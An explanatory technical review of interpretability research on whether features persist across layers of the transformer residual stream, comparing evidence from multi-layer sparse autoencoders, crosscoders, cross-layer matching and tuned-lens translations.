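# Evidence that features persist across layers in the transformer residual stream

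## The residual stream, sparse features and three meanings of persistence

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each token position instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the numbers inside a network mean, search this stream for features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the model appears to represent, usually as a direction in the space of possible vectors.

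The question of persistence is whether a feature found at one layer is still present, and still the same, at later ones. The answer affects how many features a description of the model should list. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) gives a hypothetical case in which two features stay in the stream for several layers and the model combines them into a third along the way. Analysing each layer separately would give 13 features with many connections between them. If features persist, the true count is three. The answer also matters to anyone who wants to monitor or suppress a feature, because they need to know which layers to look in.

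### How the stream carries a vector forward

Each layer has two parts, or sublayers. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position on its own. Write x(l) for the stream at one position as it enters layer l. Then

x(l+1) = x(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output, which the MLP computes from x(l) + a(l). Applying the rule repeatedly, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, shows that the stream at any layer equals the original token embedding plus every sublayer output so far. (They leave out normalisation, which comes in below.)

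This rule adds each layer's output to the old stream without multiplying the old stream by anything. If the MLP of layer 3 adds a vector v, then v is still a term in the sum at layer 4, at layer 10 and at the end of the model. Its contribution disappears only if some later output contains −v. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) concludes that information, once added, persists in its subspace unless another layer actively deletes it. The sum also gives all layers one shared space, so a direction at layer 4 can be meaningfully compared with a direction at layer 10.

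In hand-built transformers, features can persist perfectly. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a typical construction in which each layer writes only to components of the vector that are still zero, so each component is written once and every later layer can read it. Trained models have much less room. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1. They expected high demand for space in the stream and suspected that some parts of the model clear out old content to make room.

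### Why a written vector may not last

So under the update rule, a vector persists unless later layers change it, which they can do in several ways.

A later component can erase v by reading it and writing its negative. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) track this with a projection ratio, which is the dot product of the stream with v, divided by the squared length of v. A ratio of 1 means v is fully present, and a ratio near 0 means it is gone. In a small four-layer model, they found that several attention heads in the third layer remove most of what one head in the first layer wrote. This shows that erasure can happen, but not how common it is in larger models.

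A later layer can also rotate the feature. Suppose an MLP reads v and writes w − v, replacing v with w, a different direction. The model still represents that the text is French, but a researcher who tracks only v will conclude that the feature is gone. Or a later layer can recompute the property. The embeddings of the French words may still be in the residual stream, so layer 12 can identify the language from them regardless of what layer 3 did.

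Dilution can occur without any layer acting against v. Suppose a layer writes a vector of length 5 along v into a stream whose norm (its length) is 50. The vector's length is 10% of the stream's. If later additions bring the norm to 100, the same unchanged vector is only 5%. This share matters because in the common "pre-norm" design, for which *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) gives the equation, each block reads a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard size and then adds its output to the unscaled stream. A later sublayer that reads along v therefore receives half the signal it would have received at norm 50. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio for whole layers, dividing the length of a layer's update by the length of the stream it joins.

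Norms tend to grow, partly because of geometry. If a layer adds an update u to a stream x, the new squared length is |x|² + |u|² + 2x·u. An update at right angles to the stream lengthens it, and an update shortens it only if it points far enough against the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) likewise notes that addition alone pushes the norm upward unless updates systematically oppose what is already there.

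Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, report that the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019. At that rate the norm doubles roughly every 16 layers, so anything written to the stream and left unchanged halves as a share of the norm over the same span. Their favoured explanation, offered as a guess, is that normalisation makes old content hard to cancel exactly but easy to overshadow with something larger. They also saw the norm fall in some models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) treats the growth as well known in pre-norm transformers and lists several designs meant to contain it.

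### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and latents

All this assumes that researchers know which vector to follow. They usually don't, probably because of superposition, a hypothesized scheme in which a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct activations, so two dimensions can represent three features as long as few are active at once. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no method can distinguish this from no feature being active. Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language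 models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and it is one of the assumptions behind most methods for finding features.

The standard such method is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations, here residual stream vectors, from a few active units out of a large dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

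x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix E turns the stream vector x into a much longer list z, and ReLU sets the negative entries to zero. The decoder matrix D turns z back into x̂, an approximation of x. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Each entry of z is one latent, and each latent has a column of D, called its decoder direction. When a latent is active, it adds this column, multiplied by its activation, to the reconstruction. A stream with 1,000 dimensions might get a dictionary of 16,000 latents, with perhaps 50 active on any one token.

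Without a sparsity rule, the SAE could reconstruct x using thousands of latents at once, and we would learn little from them. The original rule adds a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the sum of the activations in z. Designers usually fix every decoder column at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns, without making z sparser. A Top-k SAE instead keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

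A latent is a unit of a trained dictionary, while a feature is something the model itself represents. Shi and colleagues keep the two words apart because a latent's correspondence to a feature still has to be shown. Latents are known to fail as stand-ins for features in several ways. A wide dictionary can split one feature over several latents. In absorption, a general latent does not fire on some inputs because a more specific one covers them. For example, a latent for "starts with S" fails to fire on "short", where a latent for that one word fires instead. Two SAEs trained on the same layer with different random seeds can also learn substantially different dictionaries.

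This complicates comparisons across depth. If a latent at layer 8 has no counterpart at layer 9, the feature may have disappeared, or the second SAE may have divided the same content differently. A comparison therefore needs an estimate of how often two dictionaries trained on the same layer disagree.

### Three meanings of persistence

"The same feature at a later layer" can mean three things. One can easily be true without the others, so readers learn little from a claim of persistence that doesn't specify which one it means.

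A feature persists in direction if its vector points in a similar direction across layers. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.5 is far above chance, although the vectors are still 60 degrees apart.

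A feature persists in firing if latents at different layers are active on the same tokens. For two latents, this overlap can be measured as the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. If each fires on 100 tokens and they share 80, the overlap is 80 out of 120, or about 0.67. Another measure is the correlation between their activation strengths, which also reflects whether they fire strongly on the same tokens.

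A feature persists in meaning if the same interpretation fits both latents. In practice, a person or a language model reads the text on which a latent fires most strongly and writes a short description. This is the loosest of the tests because the result depends on who writes the description and how general it is. Shi and colleagues also warn that top-activating examples can support confident descriptions even of random directions.

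The tests can give different results for the same feature. Suppose a latent at layer 6 fires on all French words, and a latent at layer 7 has almost the same decoder direction. Layer 7 also has a second latent, for French recipes, which fires in place of the first on every word of a French cookery text. The decoder direction has then persisted from layer 6 to layer 7, even though the general French latent no longer fires on those words.

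Now suppose the layer 9 MLP moves the French feature from v to a perpendicular direction w. The latents before and after the move fire on exactly the same tokens, but the cosine similarity between their directions is zero, so the feature persists in when it fires but not in its direction. Lindsey and colleagues make the same distinction between their crosscoders, which match features across layers by the data they are active on, and earlier work by Yun and colleagues, which matched them by direction.

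A firing pattern can also persist across layers while its meaning changes. In a collection of computer code, an early latent might detect a closing bracket, while a late one, active on the same tokens, raises the probability that a semicolon comes next. A description based on the late latent's effect on the output would differ from the early one's. Meaning can persist even when two latents fire on almost entirely different tokens. If one fires on words like "plaintiff" and "tort" and the other on every "the" and "of" inside a contract, an annotator might label both "legal text".

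### Short steps, long spans and two ways to persist

Similarity between neighbouring layers is limited evidence that a direction persists across many layers. If a direction turns by 18 degrees at each layer, every adjacent pair has a cosine of about 0.95, which most people would accept as a match. If the turns all go the same way, the direction has turned 90 degrees after five layers, and its cosine with the original is zero. If each turn goes into a new dimension, the cosines multiply, and the similarity after ten layers is about 0.60. This gradual change is called direction drift. A pass-through, where a latent at one layer has a very similar latent at the next, is evidence about a single step, so a chain of pass-throughs can link two orthogonal directions. Showing that the vector has lasted requires comparing the first and last directions directly.

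A good match between features many layers apart can arise through passive relay or re-derivation. In passive relay, one layer writes the vector and the residual sum carries it forward. In re-derivation, a later layer computes the property again, perhaps from the token embeddings, and writes it in the same direction or a new one. Both can produce latents that fire on the same tokens and even share a vector, so the match alone doesn't show which occurred.

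Some cases fall in between. An MLP can read the old feature and copy it onto another axis, which relays the feature actively rather than passively. A layer can also amplify a feature that an earlier layer formed, perhaps to offset dilution. Telling the cases apart requires intervening on the model. Removing the early write eliminates a purely relayed feature downstream, while a feature that a later layer derives independently survives. A copied feature also disappears, so the test shows that a feature depends on the early write but not that the vector travelled unchanged.

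### What each kind of evidence can measure

Researchers have used four approaches, each of which assumes some definition of what counts as the same feature across layers. A multi-layer SAE is a single dictionary trained on residual stream vectors from every layer. Each of its latents has one fixed direction, so researchers can measure the depths at which that direction is active. A feature whose direction changes enough across layers may appear as several latents.

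An acausal crosscoder can track a feature whose direction changes across layers. Its latents read all layers at once and reconstruct each layer with a separate decoder direction, which shows how strongly and in what direction each latent contributes there. But each latent has a single activation for all layers, so the method assumes shared firing across layers and cannot provide evidence for it.

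Cross-layer matching pairs latents from SAEs trained separately on different layers. Depending on the pairing rule, it can measure how similar the latents' directions or activations are. The differences between dictionaries described above also affect its results.

Interventions change the stream at one layer, for instance by removing or amplifying a direction, to test whether a later latent or the model's output depends on the earlier latent. Of the four, only interventions can test directly whether the stream carried a feature forward or a later layer computed it again.

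## One dictionary trained on every layer

A strict way to look for persistence is to fit one dictionary to all layers, so that a feature counts as the same only if its direction is the same. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, did this for BERT base, a 12-layer Google model whose stream has 768 dimensions. They reasoned that the residual sum makes the stream at any layer a mixture of what the layers below it wrote, so one set of directions should serve for all of them. In their model,

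x = Φα + ε, with α ≥ 0

where x is a stream vector from any layer, the columns of Φ are the dictionary's directions, α lists how strongly each direction is active (mostly zero), and ε is a small error. There is no encoder. An optimiser finds the α that best balances reconstruction error against the sum of the strengths, then adjusts Φ, and repeats.

To see where each direction matters, Yun and colleagues averaged its 1,000 largest strengths at each layer. Plotted against depth, these averages form smooth curves. Some peak early and decline slowly, while others build up and peak late. They concluded from this smoothness that the stream carries a strong early feature to the end, with its weight gradually decaying as other features join it. Some of this decay is built into BERT, which rescales the stream itself after every sublayer, so new additions shrink old ones.

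The examples show that a direction can persist while its meaning changes. One direction responds to the word "left". At layer 0 its strongest contexts mix several senses, including left hands and people who left home. At layer 2 most of them use the verb meaning "to leave", and at layer 4 all of them do. By then, strength along this direction alone separates the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. Another direction detects unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)", but only in later layers. At layers 4 and 6 it responds to brackets and numbers, and none of its 200 strongest contexts contain a conversion. The share with a conversion is 64.5% at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. A direction for African names changes much less, and 99% of its strongest contexts fit that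 description at layer 4 and 100% at layers 6, 8 and 10.

The smooth curves are weaker evidence of persistence than they look, because the method picks the 1,000 strongest tokens separately at each layer. A direction could be active on one set of tokens at layer 3 and a completely different set at layer 4, and its curve would be just as smooth. Testing whether a feature persists requires following individual tokens through the model.

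### The multi-layer SAE

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) followed individual tokens across layers. They trained one SAE on stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example, so a text of 1,000 tokens passing through 12 layers gives 12,000 examples. They first tried joining a token's vectors from all layers into one long input. They dropped this approach because, as in a crosscoder, a single set of activations would describe every layer, so they could not have plotted a latent's activity against depth. Since the residual stream preserves information, they expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active at later ones.

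They trained a Top-k SAE, standardising each stream vector to zero mean and unit variance before encoding it. In the main experiments k is 32, so at most 32 latents are active on any vector. The expansion factor, the number of latents divided by the number of stream dimensions, is 64. Pythia-70m's stream has 512 dimensions, so its SAE has 32,768 latents.

The training loss has two terms:

loss = FVU + (1/32) × AuxK

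FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the input. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction no better than always guessing the mean. Because activation norms grow with depth, training on ordinary squared error would have favoured the late layers. The AuxK term keeps latents from going unused. It uses latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens to reconstruct the error left by the active latents, and penalises the error that remains.

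Lawson and colleagues trained on a billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. They mainly studied the Pythia models, a family of open models in several sizes, and added three other models as a check. The last column below gives the rise in cross-entropy, the model's next-token prediction loss, when the reconstruction replaces the residual stream at a layer.

| Model | Variance unexplained | Rise in prediction loss |
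|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.095 | 0.404 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

The dictionary misses 8 to 11% of the variance in the Pythia models and GPT-2 small, but 21% in Gemma and 30% in Llama, so the results for the two newest models come from dictionaries that fit less well. For the three smallest Pythia models, Lawson and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each layer. The shared dictionary reconstructed each layer about as well as that layer's own SAE did. One set of fixed directions is therefore enough to describe every layer of these models, but this doesn't show that the layers share any latents. For example, Pythia-70m has six layers and its dictionary has 32,768 latents, so each layer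 could have more than 5,000 latents of its own.

### Similar neighbours, dissimilar ends

A simpler check is to compare whole stream vectors. Lawson and colleagues subtracted each layer's mean vector, then computed the cosine similarity between stream vectors at adjacent layers, averaged over 10 million tokens. Within the Pythia family, the similarity rose with model size. This agrees with *Deja Vu* (2023), which reports that in Meta's OPT models the stream vector is much longer than the update a sublayer adds and nearly at right angles to it, so adding the update barely changes the stream's direction. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports a similarity above 95% between adjacent late layers.

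Some of this similarity does not depend on the text. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that cosine similarities between neighbouring layers are often close to 1 across Llama and Qwen models, and attributes this to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's vectors to point in a narrow range of directions. Anisotropy can also make vectors from unrelated texts similar. Subtracting the mean, as Lawson and colleagues did, removes part of the effect.

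Even a corrected similarity is weak evidence about individual features, because each one makes up a small part of the stream. Suppose a stream vector of length 50 contains ten feature vectors of length 5, all at right angles to one another and to the rest of the stream. If the next layer deletes one of them, the cosine between the old and new stream is 0.995. If it deletes all ten, the cosine is still about 0.95.

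Layers also become less similar as the distance between them grows. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) measured the average angle between the stream vectors of every pair of layers in three Pythia models. Leaving out the final layer, its figures imply that the two most similar layers are about 34 degrees apart in Pythia-160M, 28 in Pythia-410M and 25 in Pythia-1B. The two least similar layers are between 81 and 86 degrees apart in all three models, which is nearly perpendicular. Whatever persists from one end of these models to the other must therefore be a small part of the stream.

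### Measuring how long a latent stays active

The multi-layer SAE allows a finer measurement. Take one latent j and one token t, add up the latent's activations over all layers, and give each layer its share of the total:

P(L = l | t, j) = z_j(x_t,l) / Σ_l′ z_j(x_t,l′)

This is a probability distribution over layers, and its variance shows how widely the latent's activity spreads. The variance is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. Pooling all the tokens on which the latent fires gives a second, broader distribution for the latent as a whole. Lawson and colleagues summarise the two with a pair of ratios:

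pooled ratio = E[Var(L | J)] / Var(L)

per-token ratio = E[Var(L | J, T)] / E[Var(L | J)]

Here J is a latent, T a token, and E an average. The pooled ratio compares the spread of a typical latent with the spread of all latents taken together. It is 0 if every latent belongs to a single layer and 1 if all latents have the same average depth. The per-token ratio is the fraction of a latent's spread that occurs within single tokens.

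For example, suppose a latent is equally active at layers 3 and 4 on one token and at layers 9 and 10 on another. The variance of the layer index is 0.25 on each token. When the two tokens are pooled, the latent's activity is spread equally over layers 3, 4, 9 and 10, with a mean of 6.5 and a variance of 9.25, so the per-token variance is 2.7% of the pooled variance. If the latent were equally active at every layer from 3 to 10 on both tokens, both variances would be 5.25 and the proportion would be 100%.

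The measured values look much more like the first case. The pooled ratio is between 54 and 88%, and broadly increases with model size, while the per-token ratio is only about 1 to 10%. On the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", many of the active latents fire at only one layer. So a latent's direction is used at many layers across different tokens, but on any one token the latent is active at few of them. Lawson and colleagues had expected a stream that carries features forward to behave differently.

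The same ratios imply different numbers of active layers depending on the model's depth. In a 24-layer model whose activity is spread evenly over the layers, the total variance is about 48. A pooled ratio of 80% and a per-token ratio of 5% would then give a per-token variance of about 1.9, close to that of a latent equally active at five neighbouring layers. In a six-layer model, the same ratios would give about 0.12, less than for a latent equally active at two neighbouring layers. The per-token figure is also an average, so a few latents that last for many layers could account for most of it while the majority appear at only one layer.

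The trend with model size holds up fairly well, since the entropy of the distributions (another measure of spread) also rises slightly in larger Pythia models. The effect of dictionary size is less clear. As Lawson and colleagues added latents, the pooled ratio rose, but the entropy and the number of layers at which a typical latent was active both fell. These measures can diverge because variance depends on how far apart the layers are. For example, a latent active at layers 0 and 5 has a larger variance than one active at layers 2, 3 and 4. Latents active at a few scattered layers can therefore produce a high pooled ratio.

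### Translating every layer into one basis

Latents may be active only briefly because each layer represents the same features in a slightly different basis. A latent with a fixed direction would then stop matching its feature after a layer or two. An earlier tool, the logit lens, had run into this problem. It applies a model's output matrix directly to intermediate stream vectors to get a prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from EleutherAI, it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) suggests that features may be represented differently at different layers, and calls this representational drift. The tuned lens corrects for it by learning a matrix and an offset for each layer, trained so that the transformed vector yields a prediction close to the model's final one.

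Lawson and colleagues applied these maps to the stream before the encoder and their inverses after the decoder. If a changing basis were the main cause of brief activity, latents should then have been active at more layers. Instead, the pooled ratio fell to between 37 and 41%. The per-token ratio rose, but part of that rise may come from a smaller denominator, which is the pooled variance. Halving that variance doubles the ratio even if nothing changes on any token. Their plots for single prompts do show activity spread over somewhat more layers, so part of the rise is probably real.

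After translation, latents cover a narrower range of depths overall but seem to last slightly longer on each token. Some of the reuse in the original dictionary may have been accidental, with a single direction carrying different content at different depths, as Yun and colleagues' unit-conversion direction did. If so, translation would separate these cases and reduce the pooled ratio.

The test can rule out only a simple kind of drift. Barez and colleagues point out that the tuned lens is designed to show what a model is likely to predict, and that its maps may obscure the intermediate steps of the computation. If a feature rotates but doesn't affect the next token, training doesn't push the map to reverse the rotation. Superposition also limits the test, because a matrix can undo a rotation that all features share, but no single matrix can realign them all if there are more features than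 dimensions and each drifts differently. Lawson and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against a shared change of basis as the main cause, but weak evidence against the drift of individual features.

### Why activity is so brief

Lawson and colleagues still favour drift as the explanation, perhaps together with the growing size of the updates to the stream. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) tests this most directly, by applying an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, unchanged, to other layers. The SAE leaves 14% of the variance unexplained on layer 8, 25% on layer 9, 30% on layer 7, 47% on layer 6 and 77% on layer 4. On layer 10 it leaves 138%, which is worse than guessing the mean.

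Some latents also fire on far more tokens than they did at layer 8. One is active on 1 to 3% of tokens at layer 8 and on at least 84% at layer 10, so it is clearly not tracking the same feature at both layers. However, the experiment doesn't isolate rotation, because the stream's length and mean also change with depth, and an unchanged SAE can't adjust for either. Features that first appear after layer 8 would also add to the error.

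If features drift, a shared dictionary might learn several latents for each one, with similar directions but active at different layers. Lawson and colleagues looked for these near-copies by comparing the decoder directions in each dictionary with an artificial set in which every vector had one noisy copy per layer. Copies in the artificial set had cosines of around 0.5, and the trained dictionaries contained few pairs that similar. On average, the cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour is 0.275 in Pythia-70m and 0.180 in Pythia-1.4b. So the dictionaries don't represent drift as a chain of small steps. But if a feature turned by 75 degrees before a new latent represented it, the two latents would have a cosine of only 0.26, and this check would miss them.

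The feature may also remain in the residual stream while its latent stops activating. With k at 32, a latent that ranks 30th at layer 5 and 35th at layer 6 drops from a positive activation to zero, even if its score has hardly changed. Dilution makes this more likely, because Lawson and colleagues rescale every vector to the same variance, so an unchanged feature adds less to its latent's score as the stream grows in magnitude.

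Some of their results fit this account. With a larger k, activity spreads over more layers by the entropy measure, and the number of active layers per latent also rises, up to a point. But those measures pool many tokens, so they don't show that a latent stays active across more layers on any single token. Checking the latent's score just before the Top-k step would be more direct. A score slightly below the cut-off would point to competition, and a score near zero would mean that the feature had moved or disappeared.

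The model may also really be replacing its features. Lawson and colleagues note that in early layers a position probably holds mostly the token itself, while later layers may encode more complex properties of the surrounding text. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compares the direction of each layer's update with that of the stream. In much of the first half of the network, the cosine between the two is negative, so the updates partly cancel the stream's existing content. Near the middle it turns positive, and later layers mostly strengthen that content. This would make early features more likely to be short-lived. But the cosine describes the stream vector as a whole, and a layer that shrinks one very large component could make it negative while leaving most features unchanged.

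All three causes probably contribute. The layer 8 experiment makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that what a fixed direction represents changes, and a limit of 32 latents is bound to cut off some features that are still present. The activation data can't show how much each cause contributes, because a latent's activation is zero whether its feature has rotated, dropped below the cut-off or vanished.

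### Later shared dictionaries

Later work has mostly used shared dictionaries to save computation or find more features, but some of it bears on persistence. Ghilardi and colleagues trained one SAE for each group of similar layers in Pythia. They required an average within-group maximum angle below 36 degrees, which split 11 layers of Pythia-160M into six groups and 23 layers of Pythia-410M into nine. A single SAE for all the layers gave the worst reconstruction, which seems to conflict with Lawson and colleagues' finding that a shared dictionary loses little reconstruction accuracy. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference. Ghilardi and colleagues trained every SAE on a billion vectors in total, so the one that covered all layers saw far fewer from each, whereas Lawson and colleagues used a billion tokens at every layer.

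Ghilardi and colleagues found that latents within a group tend to be most active at one layer, with some activity at neighbouring layers. This activity spreads more widely in larger models. Because they pooled results over a million tokens, the finding shows which layers use a latent but not how many layers it stays active for on a single token.

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li et al., 2025) introduces RouteSAE, which adds a small router to a shared SAE for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, the router scores the layers in the middle half of the model and passes the vector from the highest-scoring layer to the SAE. The SAE therefore receives each token's vector from only one layer, so its activations can't show whether a latent would have stayed active at the next layer. In the original experiments, the router gave most weight to the shallowest and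 deepest of these layers. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) retrained RouteSAE for *ScopeSAE*, and the router chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens, so the retrained model is close to an ordinary single-layer SAE. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards the router for picking whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, ScopeSAE, picks the layer whose stream vector matters most to the prediction of the next token, as estimated from the gradient. Its choices are spread over all nine candidate layers, but of 100 latents they sampled, 87 drew all their vectors from one layer and 95 drew at least 80% from one. A latent for "free", as in "free market", appeared at layer 11 in all 64 of its listed contexts, and one for forms of "act" appeared at layer 3 in all 43 of its contexts.

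This result looks very different from the pooled ratios of 54 to 88% in the multi-layer SAE, partly because the two studies count differently. ScopeSAE records one layer per token, and Zeng and colleagues sampled from latents above a threshold for strong activation, so their figures may not include weaker activity at other depths. Their result still suggests that a direction's clearest uses tend to occur at one depth, at least in this 1-billion-parameter model. Some of the reuse that Lawson and colleagues measured may therefore be weak activity, or different content that happens to lie along the same direction.

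## Crosscoders that read and rebuild all layers together

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic designed the acausal crosscoder to follow features whose directions change with depth, so it matches features across layers by when they fire. They describe the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting. Most of their cross-layer results come from an unnamed 18-layer model.

### One list of activations for all layers

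Take a single token and collect its stream vectors x_1, x_2 and so on, one per layer. The crosscoder has a separate encoder matrix for each layer. It multiplies each stream vector by its layer's encoder, adds the results together and sets negative entries to zero:

z = ReLU(Σ_l E_l x_l + b)

This gives one list of activations z for the token, shared by all layers. Each layer also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's stream vector from the shared list:

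x̂_l = D_l z + c_l

Latent j has one activation, z_j, but a different decoder vector d_j,l at each layer. Suppose a latent for French text has activation 3 on some word. It then adds 3 times its layer 4 vector to the reconstruction of layer 4, and 3 times its layer 12 vector to the reconstruction of layer 12. The two vectors can differ in direction and in length, and each vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at that layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which uses the same acausal design, sets the offsets c_l to zero and reports no meaningful effect on performance.

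The design is called acausal because later layers help to reconstruct earlier ones, although information in the model only flows forwards. This can make a feature seem to form earlier than it does. For example, a model might need several layers to determine from context that "Washington" refers to the city. A crosscoder latent for the city can read this from layer 10, and its decoder vector at layer 0 can supply part of the embedding of the word "Washington". The latent would appear to be present at layer 0, even though the model hadn't yet distinguished the city from the president there.

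The decoder lengths are also averages over tokens. If a feature is at full strength at layer 12 on half the tokens where its latent fires, and absent on the other half, the best single decoder vector for that layer has about half the full length. It would have the same length if the feature were at half strength on all of those tokens. The decoder length doesn't distinguish these cases because the crosscoder has no separate activation for layer 12.

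### Why the penalty discourages unnecessary layers

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. With the strength of the penalty written as a coefficient λ, as Barez and colleagues do, the loss for one token is

loss = Σ_l |x_l − x̂_l|² + λ Σ_j z_j (Σ_l |d_j,l|)

The penalty on each latent is its activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its decoder vectors across all layers. Using the latent at one more layer therefore raises the penalty, so training favors this only if the reconstruction error falls by more than the penalty rises.

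For example, suppose only one latent is active, and the vector it should supply has length 4 at layer 8 and 0.4 at layer 9. If the correct length at a layer is c and the latent supplies length s, that layer adds (c − s)² + λs to the loss. This is smallest when s = c − λ/2, or when s = 0 if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent supplies 3.5 at layer 8 and nothing at layer 9.

Lindsey and colleagues considered another penalty that joins a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and uses its length, √(Σ_l |d_j,l|²). In the same example, this would give about 3.5 at layer 8 and 0.35 at layer 9, so the latent would keep its weak contribution at layer 9. This penalty gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents in the whole model. They still used the sum in all their experiments, partly because it better reveals layer-specific features.

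Summing the decoder lengths across layers also makes the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs. A crosscoder latent with decoder length 1 at five layers incurs the same penalty as five SAE latents of length 1 with the same activation. If the penalty used the length of the joined decoder vector instead, it would be only √5, or about 2.2, times that of one SAE latent, which would favor spreading features over layers. A decoder length of zero at a layer doesn't prove that the feature is absent there, because the sum can push the length to zero when the feature is present but too weak to justify the penalty.

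### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether layers share structure by training a crosscoder on all layers of the 18-layer model and comparing it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. They rescaled each layer's activations so that every layer would count about equally, and used the same penalty coefficient for both methods. They searched for the best number of latents and training steps at each of several compute budgets.

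With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than separate SAEs at each layer. If the layers had nothing in common, sharing latents across them would give the crosscoder no advantage. Its lower loss suggests that many SAE latents at different layers fire on nearly the same inputs. The crosscoder can replace a group of these with one latent and use the latents it saves for other features.

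However, the SAEs did better with the same training compute. A crosscoder latent has an encoder and a decoder vector at each of the 18 layers, so a crosscoder with 100,000 latents takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with 100,000 latents each. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The factor of two gives a rough idea of how much the layers share. Without shared structure, the crosscoder would need as many latents as all the SAEs combined, and so 18 times the compute. If both methods trained for the same number of steps, needing only twice the compute means that the crosscoder reached the same loss with about a ninth as many latents as the SAEs combined. This is only an estimate, because the number of steps was also tuned. It also doesn't mean that a typical feature lasts for nine layers, since a few widespread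 features could account for much of the reduction in latents.

The crosscoder's largest advantage was in describing the whole model at once. Lindsey and colleagues counted the latents active on a token across all 18 SAEs and compared the total with the number active in the crosscoder. At a given reconstruction error, the crosscoder had far fewer active latents. A feature that lasts for ten layers can count ten times in the SAE total but only once in the crosscoder's. In principle, researchers could get a similar reduction by grouping SAE latents that fire on the same tokens, but the randomness of SAE training makes this difficult.

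These results are good evidence of redundancy between layers, but layers can be redundant without their features keeping the same meaning. The crosscoder will merge any two latents that reliably occur together, such as an early one for closing brackets and a late one that predicts semicolons. Some redundancy also comes from the architecture alone. Even an untrained transformer carries its token embeddings from layer to layer, so a crosscoder would find shared structure there too. Running the same comparison on an untrained model would show how much of the saving depends on what the model has learned.

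### How far latents spread

To see how far individual latents spread across layers, Lindsey and colleagues then plotted the decoder lengths of 50 randomly chosen latents against depth, scaling each so that its maximum was 1. Most latents peak at a particular layer, and their decoder lengths shrink in both directions from there. Some drop suddenly, which suggests a feature confined to a few layers. More often the decline is gradual, and many latents have substantial decoder lengths across most or all of the model.

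Latents in the multi-layer SAE were active at far fewer layers on any one token. This is compatible with the crosscoder results because a crosscoder latent can keep firing as its feature's direction changes across layers, and because its single activation per token can't show whether the feature was active at only a few layers.

Dilution probably explains part of the gradual decline, because the crosscoder receives each layer's activations rescaled separately. At the rate GPT-2 XL's residual stream norm grows, a vector written at layer 5 and never changed would have 59% of its original relative length at layer 17. So passive relay would produce roughly this kind of long, slow decline after the peak.

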